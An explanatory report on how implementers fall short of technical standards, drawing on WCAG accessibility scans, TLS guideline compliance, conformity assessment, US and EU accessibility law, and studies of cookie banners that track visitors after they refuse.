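# The gap between technical standards and what implementers do, and what it means for AI safety standards

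## What does it mean to follow a technical standard?

A technical standard is a published set of agreed requirements for a product, system or process. Standards specify the dimensions of shipping containers, how browsers and web servers encrypt the traffic between them, and the features that make a website usable for blind people. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone has more than 24,000 standards, according to *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), a study of what older industries can teach people who write AI standards.

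Most standards are not binding by themselves. Organisations often adopt a standard, or announce that they meet it, without doing everything in it. Researchers can measure the gap between the standard and what organisations do when outsiders can inspect the system, as with websites, cookie banners and encrypted connections. Governments and companies are now writing safety standards for AI systems, which are much harder for outsiders to inspect. The older fields offer the best record of what happens after a standard is published.

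### Standards, guidance, codes and laws

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) show how the different kinds of document fit together. Despite the name, WCAG is a standard, published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's shared formats. Its testable requirements, called success criteria, have three levels, from A (the most basic) through AA to AAA (the most demanding). W3C has also published a much larger body of techniques and explanations. This material is guidance, meaning advice on how to reach a goal, with no penalty of its own. According to W3C's *The WCAG 2 Documents*, the techniques neither set nor change requirements, so a developer can ignore all of them and still meet the standard.

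Legislators seldom want to write technical detail, so they point to a standard. The EU's accessibility laws set general duties, and the European standard EN 301 549, which incorporates WCAG, supplies the detail. An implementer, meaning whoever builds or runs the system, gets a "presumption of conformity" by following a standard that the European Commission has cited for this purpose. Authorities then assume that the implementer has met the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

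A code of practice is usually a set of commitments about conduct that an industry draws up for its members, or a regulator draws up with the firms it oversees. Signing is often voluntary, but customers and regulators can hold a firm to its commitments once it has signed. Some laws also let a firm use a code to show that it has met a legal duty.

hidde.blog's *Two words that are often confused* distinguishes conforming to a standard, which a website does, from complying with a law, which an organisation does. Conformance and compliance can differ because a law may add requirements to the standard, drop some, or allow other ways of meeting the duty. Draft minutes in W3C's *AGWG Teleconference* (2026) show that the chairs of the WCAG working group discussed this confusion at a meeting in May 2026. They listed it among the main problems they faced, along with the belief that a conforming site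 must be accessible.

### MUST, SHOULD and MAY

Some statements in a standard are more binding than others. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's protocols, grades its requirements with a small set of key words. Bradner (1997) defines them in *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels*, which engineers know as RFC 2119.

MUST marks an absolute requirement and MUST NOT an absolute prohibition. SHOULD is weaker. An implementer may have valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an optional item. One vendor may include it because its customers want it and another may leave it out, but the two products still have to work together. Bradner urged specification writers to use the strong words sparingly, where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour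 could cause harm, and not to use them to impose a favourite method.

Compliance with a SHOULD is hard to measure from outside, because a server whose administrator rejected the recommendation after careful thought looks the same as one whose administrator never read it.

The force of these words also depends on the document they appear in. A MUST in a voluntary guideline binds only people who have chosen to follow the guideline or whose employer has told them to. National cybersecurity agencies publish many such documents on Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts web traffic. *Automating Compliance for Improving TLS Security Postures*, by Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues, converts guidelines from the United States, Germany, France and Italy into a list that a computer can check, and grades every item in RFC 2119 terms. The French guideline forbids the obsolete version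 TLS 1.0, while the Italian one only discourages it. RFC 2119 has no ranking that would settle such conflicts, so the researchers had to build two, one favouring security and one favouring old equipment. They also had to decide what counts as failure. They class a website as "not compliant" if it breaks a single MUST or MUST NOT, and put a site that departs only from recommendations in a milder category. Another team could draw that line elsewhere and publish a different failure rate for the same servers.

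### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that requirements are met. The supplier (first party), the customer (second party) or an independent body (third party) can carry it out.

A supplier can test its own product and issue a supplier's declaration of conformity. A customer can inspect or test the product before buying it. An independent body can also test it and, if satisfied, may issue a certification, a written statement that the product, process or person meets the requirements. Under the definitions on Standards Portal, a reference site of the American National Standards Institute, only an independent body can certify. In accreditation, another independent body attests that the certifier or laboratory is competent to do its work. The accreditor does not examine the product itself.

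Each of these arrangements has a weakness. Suppliers know their systems best but also gain the most from a favourable assessment. Customers have good reason to be strict but often lack the time or skill. One member of the WCAG working group said in May 2026 that procurement staff should review suppliers' accessibility statements but generally do not. According to NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, independent bodies have no interest in the deal between buyer and seller but do have a financial interest in the assessment itself. That interest can lead to symbolic compliance, in which a firm obtains the certificate but leaves its practice largely unchanged.

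Another difficulty is that a test covers the product only as it stood that day. NIST lists surveillance, meaning repeated checks after the first approval, as its own stage of assessment and explains it with the question "What about assurances next week?" Repeated checks matter a great deal for a website that changes hourly, though they may not matter much for a bridge bolt.

### Three gaps under one name

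When someone reports that an organisation "does not follow the standard", the phrase can cover three quite different situations.

The simplest gap is a breach, where the implementer has not done something the text requires. For example, a web page might show a photograph without the required text alternative, a short description that a screen reader speaks aloud, so a blind visitor can't tell what the photograph shows.

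Another is empty conformance, where the implementer meets the requirement without achieving its purpose. Suppose the photograph's text alternative is just the word "image". The page passes a common automated test, described in W3C's *Image has non-empty accessible name*, because the test checks only that some text is present. The blind visitor hears "image" and is no better off. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group at Utah State University, found in its annual scan of a million home pages that 13.4% of the images with text alternatives had questionable or repetitive ones, such as "image", "blank", a file name or a copy of the neighbouring text.

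The page in this example passes the presence check but breaches the full success criterion behind it. The criterion requires a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose" (W3C, *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)*), and W3C's *Technique F30* lists the placeholder "image" as a failure. Whether an observer sees empty conformance or a breach therefore depends on how much of the requirement they test, and a team that works from a scanner's report will easily come to treat the scanner's check as the standard.

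Conformance can be empty even when every criterion is tested fully and honestly. *Accessibility, Conformance, & Regulation (Compliance)*, a set of slides for the people drafting the next version of WCAG, says that a site may meet the guidelines and still shut out some users, and that a site many people can use may fall short of them. One reason a conforming site can shut people out, raised at the May 2026 meeting, is that not every blind person has assistive software. WCAG rests on the assumption that people can reach a page's content if its code exposes that content to such software.

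In the remaining situation, the standard is out of date and an implementer departs from it by doing something sound. Germenia and colleagues found that fourteen of fifteen US federal department websites broke NIST's 2019 guideline on TLS by offering an encryption method called ChaCha20-Poly1305. NIST had not singled the method out as dangerous, but its guideline rules out every method missing from its list. The 2018 specification of TLS 1.3 recommends that software support it. In a smaller example, WCAG 2.2 dropped a requirement called Parsing, on well-formed page code, because assistive software no longer depends on it. AbilityNet (2025), a British charity, warns readers who move between versions about this change. A page with harmless coding errors can therefore satisfy the current standard and break the original text of WCAG 2.1. That version is the basis of the European standard that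 EU law still cites, according to a reference page by sitebrunch, a German web consultancy.

A regulator that treats all of these cases as breaches will use its effort badly. Fining those fourteen departments over ChaCha20-Poly1305 would not make anyone's connection safer, and a campaign to fill in missing text alternatives could produce many that say only "image" and don't describe the picture.

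### Fifty-five requirements at once

WCAG 2.2 has 55 success criteria at levels A and AA, the levels that laws and policies usually adopt. A page conforms only if all of it meets the chosen level in full. According to guidance from the UK's Department for Education, for example, a page with an inaccessible data report embedded in it does not conform, even if the rest of the page is accessible.

Meeting all 55 criteria is demanding. If a page meets each criterion independently with probability *p*, it meets all 55 with probability *p*⁵⁵.

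| Chance of meeting each criterion | Share of pages meeting all 55 | Average criteria failed per page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6% | 2.75 |
| 0.98 | 33% | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 58% | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 0.06 |

If developers met each criterion 98% of the time, independently of the others, about a third of their pages would conform. Even at 99%, under the same assumption, every page of a ten-page site would conform only about 0.4% of the time. Regulators still apply WCAG's page-by-page test to whole sites and apps, which the working group's chairs described in May 2026 as often unrealistic.

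The assumption of independence is false, because both failures and successes cluster. One template or one careless team produces many defects together. In WebAIM's 2025 scan, home pages made with the site builder Webflow averaged 28 detected errors, and those made with 1C-Bitrix averaged 97. Successes cluster because a page automatically satisfies any criterion that applies to none of its content, according to the W3C explanation quoted in *Success criteria not applicable* (Henry, 2009). A page without sound or video therefore meets all the criteria on captions and audio description. Clustering raises the share of fully conforming pages above the figures in the table. If 99% of pages meet each criterion, the share meeting all 55 could range from 45%, if every failure falls on a different page, to 99%, if the same 1% of pages fail every criterion.

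Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. WebAIM found text with too little contrast on 79.1% of home pages. Because of that one criterion, at most about 21% of the pages could conform fully, even if every page met the other 54.

A headline such as "95% of pages fail" could therefore be true whether the typical page misses three of 55 criteria or twenty. The rate means little without the number and kind of failures. A low count doesn't excuse the failures, since a single unlabelled field in a payment form can stop a purchase.

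W3C is looking for a less rigid way to define conformance. In its draft of WCAG 3, it expects that some requirements will not count towards the base level of conformance. Working group members have also discussed letting a site claim conformance for its "essential paths", such as the steps of a purchase. One member objected, citing a real case in which the assessors had left advertisements out of the path. The advertisements carried discounts that disabled customers could not get.

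### What an outsider can see

Surveys of a million pages rely on software, which can check only part of what a standard requires. W3C's *Understanding Test Rules for WCAG 2 Success Criteria* describes the published test rules as partial checks that look for failures. For example, one rule checks whether a table cell has a header, but not whether the header is the right one. A page that fails a rule does not satisfy the criterion, but passing shows only that the page does not have that particular failure.

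Most of what automated tests miss requires judgement about meaning. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* (2020) gives the example of a picture with the text alternative "red, white, and blue bird". Software finds nothing wrong with this text, but a person sees at once that the picture is the American Airlines logo and that the text should name the company.

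A scan therefore gives a lower bound on failures. Every page with a reliably detected failure is non-conforming, and so are an unknown number of the pages where the scan finds none. WebAIM interprets its own results this way, describing the true rate of full conformance as "certainly lower" than the share of pages where its tool found no failures.

The bound holds only if the tool raises no false alarms, and WebAIM claims no more than a "very high likelihood" that the errors it detects are WCAG failures. WCAG also lets a faulty page conform if it offers a conforming alternate version, which a scanner may not notice. The bound covers only the pages in the sample, at the moment of the scan. A survey of home pages does not cover checkout pages or anything behind a login, and a site that shows different content to different visitors may conform for only some of them.

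## How many websites meet the accessibility guidelines?

Very few websites meet the guidelines. In WebAIM's 2026 scan of a million popular home pages, software detected at least one WCAG failure on 95.9% of them, according to the web designer Matthias Ott (2026) in *This, Still Not for Everyone*. Software misses many failures, so the share of pages that conformed is lower than the remaining 4.1%.

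### How WCAG is built

WCAG 2.2 has four principles: content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust (able to work with many browsers and kinds of assistive software). The principles are divided into 13 guidelines, which state broad aims, and each guideline has success criteria. Only the criteria determine conformance, according to W3C's *WCAG 2 Overview*. The criteria have three levels. For video, Level A requires captions on recordings, AA adds captions for live video, and AAA adds sign language for recordings.

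W3C published version 2.0 of the guidelines in 2008. Version 2.1 added 17 criteria in 2018, and version 2.2 added nine in 2023. Each version keeps the earlier criteria, except that 2.2 dropped the one called Parsing, so a site that meets 2.2 also meets 2.0 and 2.1. W3C has not withdrawn any of the three, and laws in different places cite different versions.

A site can conform without its owner claiming that it does, but a formal conformance claim must give the date, the version of WCAG, the level, the pages it covers and the technologies they rely on, such as HTML. Every page of a process has to conform, according to the summary of the rules that the UK's Department for Education (DfE) gives its developers, so a shop can't claim conformance for its basket page if the payment page that follows it fails.

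### The WebAIM Million

WebAIM takes its home pages from Tranco, a ranking that combines several lists of popular websites, and drops pages that return errors or have almost no content. A program called WAVE loads each remaining page, including its scripts and styles, and checks the result. WAVE can detect a missing form label or text that is too faint, but not a label that makes no sense. HTTP Archive, which runs similar tests on 17 million websites a month, cites a comparison by the British government's web team in which every popular tool detected less than half of the accessibility errors.

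The share of pages with detected failures was 97.8% in 2019 and 98.1% in 2020. It then fell every year, to 94.8% in 2025, but rose in 2026 to 95.9%, the same as in 2024. Errors per page rose from 51 in 2025 to 56.1 in 2026, which WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) calls a "significant setback".

Progress before the rise was less steady than Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) suggests. The web agency's blog post presents the rise as a clear reversal after six years of steady improvement, but errors per page had already jumped from 50 in 2023 to 56.8 in 2024, according to WebAIM. The 2026 average is still slightly below that peak. A new list of sites and stricter tests may explain part of the 2024 jump.

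Ott suggests that a statistician would attribute the latest rise in the share of failing pages to normal variation. Sampling error is too small to explain the rise, because in a random sample of a million pages it would shift the share by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. But the list of popular sites changes from year to year, and the tool can change too. Either could move the result by a full point. The seven-year trend, a fall of about two points, is more informative than the latest rise.

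Pages also grew. WebAIM counted an average of 1,437 elements per home page in 2026, up 14% from 1,257 in 2025 and 22.5% from 1,173 in 2024. An element is a piece of content or layout, such as a link, a heading or a box. Another agency's post, Priority Pixels' *Web accessibility is getting worse according to the 2026 WebAIM Million report* (2026), mistakenly gives the two-year rise of 22.5% as the rise in a single year. Errors grew more slowly than elements, so the error rate fell from one in 24 elements to one in 26. A blind visitor still meets more barriers per page, and WebAIM warns that extra layout boxes can lower the error rate without removing any barrier.

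### Six simple failures

Six kinds of failure account for 96% of all detected errors.

| Failure | Typical fix | Home pages affected, 2025 | Home pages affected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | Change a colour | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Image without a text alternative | Write a short description | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| Form field without a label | Attach a name to the field | 48.2% | 51% |
| Empty link | Add text to the link | 45.4% | 46.3% |
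| Empty button | Add text to the button | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| No page language | Add one attribute to the code | 15.8% | 13.5% |

The difficulty of the standard probably doesn't explain the whole gap. More than one home page in eight doesn't declare its language, which takes only a few characters of code. Full conformance is also possible. Testers preparing W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Implementation Report* looked for real sites that met the requirements and used some to demonstrate full conformance at AA and even AAA.

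The 96% is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Scanners find mostly simple failures because those are the ones they can detect, so confusing instructions hardly affect the count, however common they are. The count also includes every instance of a failure, so one badly chosen colour in a template can add dozens of errors. Low-contrast text made up 29.6 of the 51 errors on the average page in 2025. Even if developers removed all six kinds of failure, about two detected errors per page would remain.

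Labelling one form is easy, but conformance is also harder on large, complex sites whose pages change constantly, which are the main subject of W3C's 2020 draft on the problems of conformance. Difficulty may well explain why so few sites conform in full, but not why a site lacks a language attribute. WebAIM gives a more plausible reason for such failures, which is that organisations easily overlook barriers that affect only disabled users and give other work priority, even though proven fixes are readily available.

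### Does accessibility markup make pages worse?

Many pages use ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of attributes meant to help assistive software identify custom-built controls, such as a styled box that works as a menu. In 2025, pages with ARIA averaged 57 detected errors, compared with 27 on pages without it.

In the same scan, 35% of ARIA menus created barriers because developers had left out other markup that the menus need. But WebAIM does not conclude that ARIA caused the 30 extra errors. Pages that use ARIA are also more complex, which gives developers more chances to make mistakes.

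Results from other years strengthen this doubt. Pages with ARIA averaged 23 more errors than pages without it in WebAIM's 2022 scan, but 17 more in 2026, when the averages were 59.1 and 42, according to Priority Pixels. Between 2025 and 2026, the average rose by two errors for pages with ARIA and by 15 for pages without it, an increase ARIA did not cause. The mix of pages in each group may have changed. To isolate the effect of ARIA, a researcher would have to compare pages of similar size and purpose, or the same pages before and after developers added it.

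### What the law requires, and from when

In the United States, regulations under Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act have required the technology that federal agencies buy, build and use to meet WCAG 2.0 at level AA since January 2018. State and local governments come under title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bans discrimination but for decades had no rule naming a web standard. In April 2024 the Department of Justice issued a rule requiring WCAG 2.1 AA. Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply.

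The Department postponed that deadline four days before it arrived. Larger governments now have until 26 April 2027, and smaller ones and special districts until 26 April 2028. The general duty not to discriminate still applies.

The Department of Justice wrote in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) that it was extending the deadlines because it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments, and because generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. An education association had warned that a rush would lead schools to tick boxes instead of making lasting improvements. Disability advocates opposed any delay, and one organisation pointed out that the rule had already been under consideration for 14 years.

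Another of the Department's reasons confuses a standard with guidance. The 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 links to explanatory pages that W3C can edit at any time, and the Department says that these pages "alter the requirements". They can't, because they are only guidance. The rule adopts the text at a dated web address, and W3C states that the standard at a dated address does not change. But if the Department can mistake guidance for the standard, a county's web manager may do the same.

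The Department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion in present value over ten years. In its table, about $1.0 billion of this comes from paying the large set-up cost a year later. The other $1.7 billion is a year of upkeep that drops out of the ten-year window. The delay also removes a year of accessible websites from that window, and the Department could not put a figure on the benefits lost.

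The requirements may change too. The National Association of Counties' *DOJ rule grants extension on ADA web-based accessibility requirements* (2026) reports that the Department of Justice plans to explore ways to lower the cost of compliance. WebAIM reports that the US health department has also granted a one-year extension to the organisations it funds.

In the European Union, the Web Accessibility Directive covers public bodies. Since 28 June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has also covered many private firms, including online shops and banks. According to W3C, most organisations use WCAG and EN 301 549 to address the Act's requirements. sitebrunch reports that a new version of EN 301 549, built on WCAG 2.2, came out in September 2026. The Commission has not yet cited it in the EU's Official Journal, so the older version, with WCAG 2.1, still applies. WebAIM's 2026 results are weak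 evidence of whether the Act works, because WebAIM scanned sites from all over the world only eight months after the Act took effect.

### Why do US government pages have fewer errors?

WebAIM's 2025 scan detected an average of 19.6 errors per page on the 1,967 home pages under .gov, the domain of American public bodies, compared with 51 across the whole sample. Legal duties may explain the gap, as may other differences between .gov pages and the rest.

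Pages in English averaged 39.8 errors, so comparing government pages only with English-language pages shrinks the gap from 31 errors to 20. The purpose of the pages may also matter, because government home pages seldom sell things or carry advertising. Shopping sites averaged 71.2 errors, and pages with Google's AdSense advertisements averaged 65.5. Simpler pages could account for a good part of the remaining gap, though the scan's results don't include the number of elements on .gov pages.

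Simplicity probably doesn't fully explain the low .gov figure. Government sites worldwide, a category that WebAIM assigned using AI, averaged 37.2 errors in 2025, nearly twice the .gov figure. *Government websites lead on accessibility, but widespread issues remain* (GPSJ, 2026), an article in a British public-sector magazine, reports an average of 42.4 for 2026. Something specific to American public bodies seems to help. Section 508 is a plausible cause, but it can't be the only one, because many .gov pages belong to states, counties and cities, which it doesn't cover. Low counts can also occur without a special legal duty. Pages under .io, a domain popular with technology start-ups, averaged 31.8 errors.

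Procurement could extend the law's effect beyond the agencies it binds. A firm that makes its software accessible to win federal contracts may sell the same product to a city. The title II rule also covers content that governments provide "through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a county remains responsible when disabled people can't use a supplier's payment page. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, argues that the postponed deadline is now tight and that governments should concentrate on what they buy. This only works if governments check suppliers' claims about accessibility.

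The new deadlines will allow a better test of whether the legal duty matters than any comparison of .gov with the rest of the web. Researchers could track the home pages of large cities, small towns and federal agencies from now until 2028. If the duty matters, large cities should improve first, around April 2027, and small towns a year later, while federal pages should stay roughly the same.

### Overlays and the accessiBe case

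An organisation with a deadline and no accessibility staff can buy an overlay, which looks like a short cut. An overlay is a script that the owner adds to a website, usually with a line or two of code. It runs in each visitor's browser and tries to repair the page there, for instance by guessing missing image descriptions, but it leaves the site's own code unchanged. Most overlays also add a button for changing colours and text size. An overlay has much the same weakness as a scanner, since it can repair only the problems it can detect. If it guesses an image description wrongly, it may mislead a blind visitor more than a missing description would.

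accessiBe sold an overlay called accessWidget. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, accused the company of falsely claiming that accessWidget could make any website comply with WCAG. The Commission also alleged that accessiBe had presented paid reviews as independent opinions. The company agreed to pay $1 million, and the Commission made the order final in April 2025. The order forbids accessiBe to claim that its automated products can make any website meet WCAG unless it has evidence for the claim. Because the company settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

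The Commission was enforcing consumer protection law, not an accessibility rule. WCAG does not by itself bind a private American company, but a company can break the law by falsely claiming that it meets WCAG or helps others meet it. The case did not fix any customer's website. In *The web got harder to navigate this year*, an accessiBe post on WebAIM's 2026 figures, a long-time screen reader user calls for building accessibility in from the start instead of patching pages afterwards.

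### The contrast formula and its critics

Low contrast is the most common detected failure, and some specialists think WCAG measures it badly. The test first works out how much light each colour gives off. It converts the red, green and blue values from the screen's scale to amounts of light between 0 and 1, then weights them by the eye's sensitivity:

*L* = 0.2126*R* + 0.7152*G* + 0.0722*B*

The contrast ratio compares the lighter colour, *L*₁, with the darker, *L*₂:

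ratio = (*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05)

The added 0.05 allows for stray light on the screen. The ratio runs from 1, for identical colours, to 21, for black and white. Level AA requires at least 4.5 for ordinary text and 3 for large text.

Critics say the formula overstates the contrast of dark colours. They prefer the Accessible Perceptual Contrast Algorithm (APCA), which scores light text on dark differently from dark text on light. Under its guidance, text that people need to read should score at least 60, long passages should score higher, and minor items such as hints in empty form fields should score at least 30. The table shows the results of WCAG's formula and version 0.1.9 of APCA's for three pairs of colours.

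| Text and background | WCAG ratio | WCAG AA, ordinary text | APCA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey (#757575) on white | 4.6 | Pass | 72 |
| The same grey on black | 4.6 | Pass | 30 |
| White on a slightly lighter grey (#808080) | 3.9 | Fail | 72 |

WCAG rates the first two pairs as equally readable, while APCA puts the grey on black at the bottom of its usable range. WCAG fails the white text on grey, which APCA rates as highly as the grey on white. If APCA is right, WebAIM's figure of 83.9%, which is based on WCAG's test, includes some pages with readable text and leaves out others with text that is hard to read.

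pawn002, in *Safe on Paper*, describes what this disagreement meant in practice. The pseudonymous writer built Contrast Chaser, a colour tool that spread through US federal agencies, and came to believe that the official formula was passing text that people with low vision could not read. One complaint is that the formula ignores the size and weight of letters. This is slightly unfair, since WCAG has a lower threshold for large text, and bold text counts as large at a smaller size. But below that cut-off it does treat a hairline font like a sturdy one.

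Adding APCA to the tool created a legal problem, because a team that followed its advice could choose white text on mid-grey and break the regulation. The change needed agreement from people worried about delay, people worried about liability, and people responsible for keeping the rules consistent across the organisation. pawn002 removed other unofficial advice from the tool, left the official text test untouched, presented APCA as extra guidance, and waited for a good moment to raise it with the leadership. The change eventually went through.

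APCA also has critics, and the evidence that the old formula is flawed is stronger than the evidence that APCA is the right replacement. Much of the supporting work comes from its developer, Andrew Somers, and there are few independent tests with readers. APCA also replaces two thresholds with a table of thresholds that vary by font size and weight, which is harder to teach and to write into a contract. The WCAG working group removed APCA from its draft of WCAG 3 in 2023, and pawn002 reports that the W3C subgroup evaluating it has since become inactive.

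### Where WCAG 3 stands

WCAG 3 could settle the contrast question, but not soon. W3C has been publishing drafts since 2021 and says the working draft, updated in March 2026, "still has several years of work". WebAIM also expects the requirements to change a great deal over the next few years (*March 2026 Newsletter*, 2026). W3C will not withdraw WCAG 2 when WCAG 3 is finished, and it expects some organisations to stay with the old standard. It expects a site that meets WCAG 2.2 AA to meet most, but not all, of the new minimum level.

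The draft also introduces "assertions", which are statements about how an organisation works. An organisation might assert that it tested its videos with people who need captions or transcripts and fixed the problems they found. No scanner could detect such work, and it may do more for users than another automated check. But assertions would be hard to verify. The draft requires the organisation to publish who is making the assertion, its date and when the testing took place. It only recommends keeping internal records of how many people took part, their disabilities and the problems they found.

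## Do cookie banners carry out the choices they record?

Many websites record a visitor's refusal correctly and then track the visitor anyway. Outsiders can check this because a browser shows which cookies a page has stored and which companies it has contacted. A cookie is a short piece of text that a website, or an advertising company with code on that website, stores in the visitor's browser. Some cookies remember what is in a shopping basket, while others let an advertising company recognise the same browser across sites.

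### The legal duty

According to the law firm Freshfields, Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive requires websites to get consent before they store or read non-essential cookies. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), visitors must give that consent freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what it covers and through a clear action. They must also be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. In October 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box does not count as valid consent.

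The GDPR also lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) reports that European privacy regulators do not accept this as a basis for tracking or advertising. Britain kept the EU's rules when it left, but has since exempted some low-risk cookies, including certain analytics cookies.

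### One click on "reject"

The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is the advertising industry's voluntary standard for recording these choices and passing them on. IAB Europe, a trade association, published the specification in April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect. By the end of 2025, 953 vendors (advertising, measurement and similar companies) and 181 consent management platforms (companies that supply the banners) had registered, according to PPC Land's *TCF enforcement more than doubled in 2025, IAB Europe report shows*. Each vendor declares which of eleven purposes it pursues, such as building an advertising profile. Purpose 1, storing or reading information on a user's device, covers cookies and always requires consent.

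On a site that uses the TCF, a refusal should travel like this:

1. The page loads and the platform's script displays the banner. Other companies' scripts should wait. The choice is lost at once if one of them sets a tracking cookie first, or if the banner offers no way to refuse.
2. The visitor clicks "reject". The platform encodes the answer as a TC string, a line of characters that holds a 1 or a 0 for each purpose and each vendor, and stores it in the browser. A faulty platform can store a yes.
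3. Vendors' scripts ask the platform for the string or receive it inside a web address, and may forward it to companies bidding to show an advertisement. A script can fail to ask, and a company along the way can alter the string.
4. Each vendor reads the string and should set no tracking cookie. But the string is only a message and can't block anything, so a vendor can ignore it.

The string doesn't bind companies that never joined the TCF, which may have scripts on the page, or the site itself, which may set its own cookies. The site can block cookies from either source through its platform, but only if someone has listed each cookie and put it in the right category.

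Companies that receive a consent string also have no good way to check it. AdExchanger's *The TCF, IAB Europe's GDPR Workaround, Got Shot Down By Belgium's DPA* describes how a rogue employee at a platform or publisher could falsify strings to allow targeted advertising, and neither IAB Europe nor the advertisers could tell.

### The record is usually right

Matte and colleagues were the first to systematically compare the choices visitors make with the strings that platforms store. They crawled 28,257 European sites and found TCF banners on 1,426 of them. On 141 of these, the platform had stored consent before the visitor clicked anything. The researchers then examined 560 sites in languages they could read, and found at least one suspected violation on 304, or 54%. They wrote "suspected" because only a court can confirm a violation.

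Most of the 304 sites had a badly designed banner. On 236 sites, some options were preselected, and 38 sites gave visitors no way to refuse. Only 27 sites, about 5%, stored full consent after the visitor explicitly refused.

In *A Study of GDPR Compliance under the Transparency and Consent Framework*, Smith, Torres-Agüero and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of the TCF on 2,230 sites in mid-2023. Their crawler connected through servers in the EU, declined consent, and decoded every consent string it could find in cookies and network traffic. On 97.8% of the sites, the string recorded the refusal as the TCF requires. Of the 48 sites that failed, 29 used the same platform, run by the media company Ringier Axel Springer Polska, which recorded consent on all its sites in the sample.

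The 97.8% figure probably overstates compliance with the TCF. The researchers left out sites where their crawler could not refuse consent, and 87% of the remaining sites used one platform, Didomi. Even so, a site that installs a mainstream platform will probably store the right string.

### Cookies after a refusal

Smith and colleagues also looked up the cookies from the same visits in the Cookiepedia database and counted those used for targeting or advertising.

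| What the string recorded after the refusal | Sites | Share with tracking cookies |
|---|---|---|
| No claim to use any data | 605 | 30.8% |
| Legitimate interest only, within TCF rules | 1,589 | 59.6% |
| Consent, or legitimate interest for Purpose 1 | 48 | 83.0% |

Tracking cookies therefore appeared on about half of the sites whose strings were correct. In the first row, no company had claimed any legal basis. Legitimate interest doesn't justify the cookies in the second row, because setting a cookie falls under Purpose 1, for which the TCF accepts only consent. Sites whose strings had no legitimate interest claims set fewer tracking cookies, but the string may not be the reason, since sites that depend on tracking may be more likely to claim legitimate interest.

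A site can therefore install a registered consent platform, store each user's choice correctly and still have everyone who refuses tracked. The technical standard covers how the choice is recorded and sent, but whether it is obeyed depends on the companies that receive it. The TCF's policies forbid registered vendors to set cookies after a refusal, so a vendor that does so clearly breaches them. The website's conformance does not protect users who refuse, much as image descriptions that all say "image" do not help people who can't see the images.

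Studies that go beyond the TCF have found the same problem. Bouhoula and colleagues examined 97,000 European websites, using software to interpret the banner text and compare the declared purposes with the cookies that appeared. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) reports that 65.4% of the sites with a reject option still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. Some of the difference from Smith and colleagues' figure may come from analytics cookies, which they did not treat as a threat to privacy.

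In *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, Tang, Bui and Shin (2025) describe a tool they built, ConsentChk, which opens a banner's preference menu, sets the choices and compares them with the cookies that follow. They ran it on 1,793 popular sites from eight English-speaking regions. It checks for rejected cookies that appear anyway and for "undeclared" cookies, which the banner never mentions. They also count contradictions, such as a cookie listed as both "strictly necessary" and "targeting" when the visitor has refused only the second.

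ConsentChk detected at least one violation on 96.2% of the sites when it visited from Ireland and on 97.7% when it visited from Michigan. Michigan has no general privacy law, so a violation there means that a site departed from its banner's own terms, which is not necessarily illegal. The sites averaged about ten more violations each when visited from Michigan than from Ireland. Platforms adapt the banner and its behaviour to the visitor's location.

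Many websites also keep using cookies after visitors withdraw their consent. In *Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, Kancherla, Bielova and colleagues (2025) accepted cookies on popular websites, searched by hand for a way to withdraw consent, and recorded what changed. They worked from inside the EU between March and June 2024. Of the 200 most popular sites, 158 loaded. The researchers could test the effect on advertising and analytics cookies on 120 sites, and 69 of these (57.5%) kept using them after the researchers withdrew consent.

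In a separate sample of 136 sites with TCF strings, 22 still stored the visitor's consent after the visitor had withdrawn it. On 101 sites, third parties that had received the consent in a web request never received the withdrawal. This figure is weaker evidence of law-breaking than the others, because regulators have not set specific rules for informing third parties. A vendor might also learn of the withdrawal by requesting the string from the platform on the visitor's next visit.

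The most recent measurements come from Clarke and Mehrnezhad, who visited 3,000 sites at three levels of popularity from Britain in May 2026. Of the 2,061 that loaded, 1,058 showed a banner. They compared every network request with the lists that ad blockers use to recognise trackers, and waited a minute in each consent state to catch late requests.

| | Before a choice | After acceptance | After refusal |
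|---|---|---|---|
| Sites measured | 1,058 | 899 | 602 |
| Average tracker requests | 43.4 | 218.5 | 44.5 |
| Median tracker requests | 16 | 51 | 18 |
| Average cookies | 12.7 | 50.6 | 12.8 |

Clicking "reject" avoids the fivefold rise in tracking that follows acceptance, so it is clearly worth doing. But it doesn't bring tracking below its level when the page loaded, and the page should not have been tracking anyone yet. A tracker request alone doesn't prove a breach, because the request may not store or read anything on the device.

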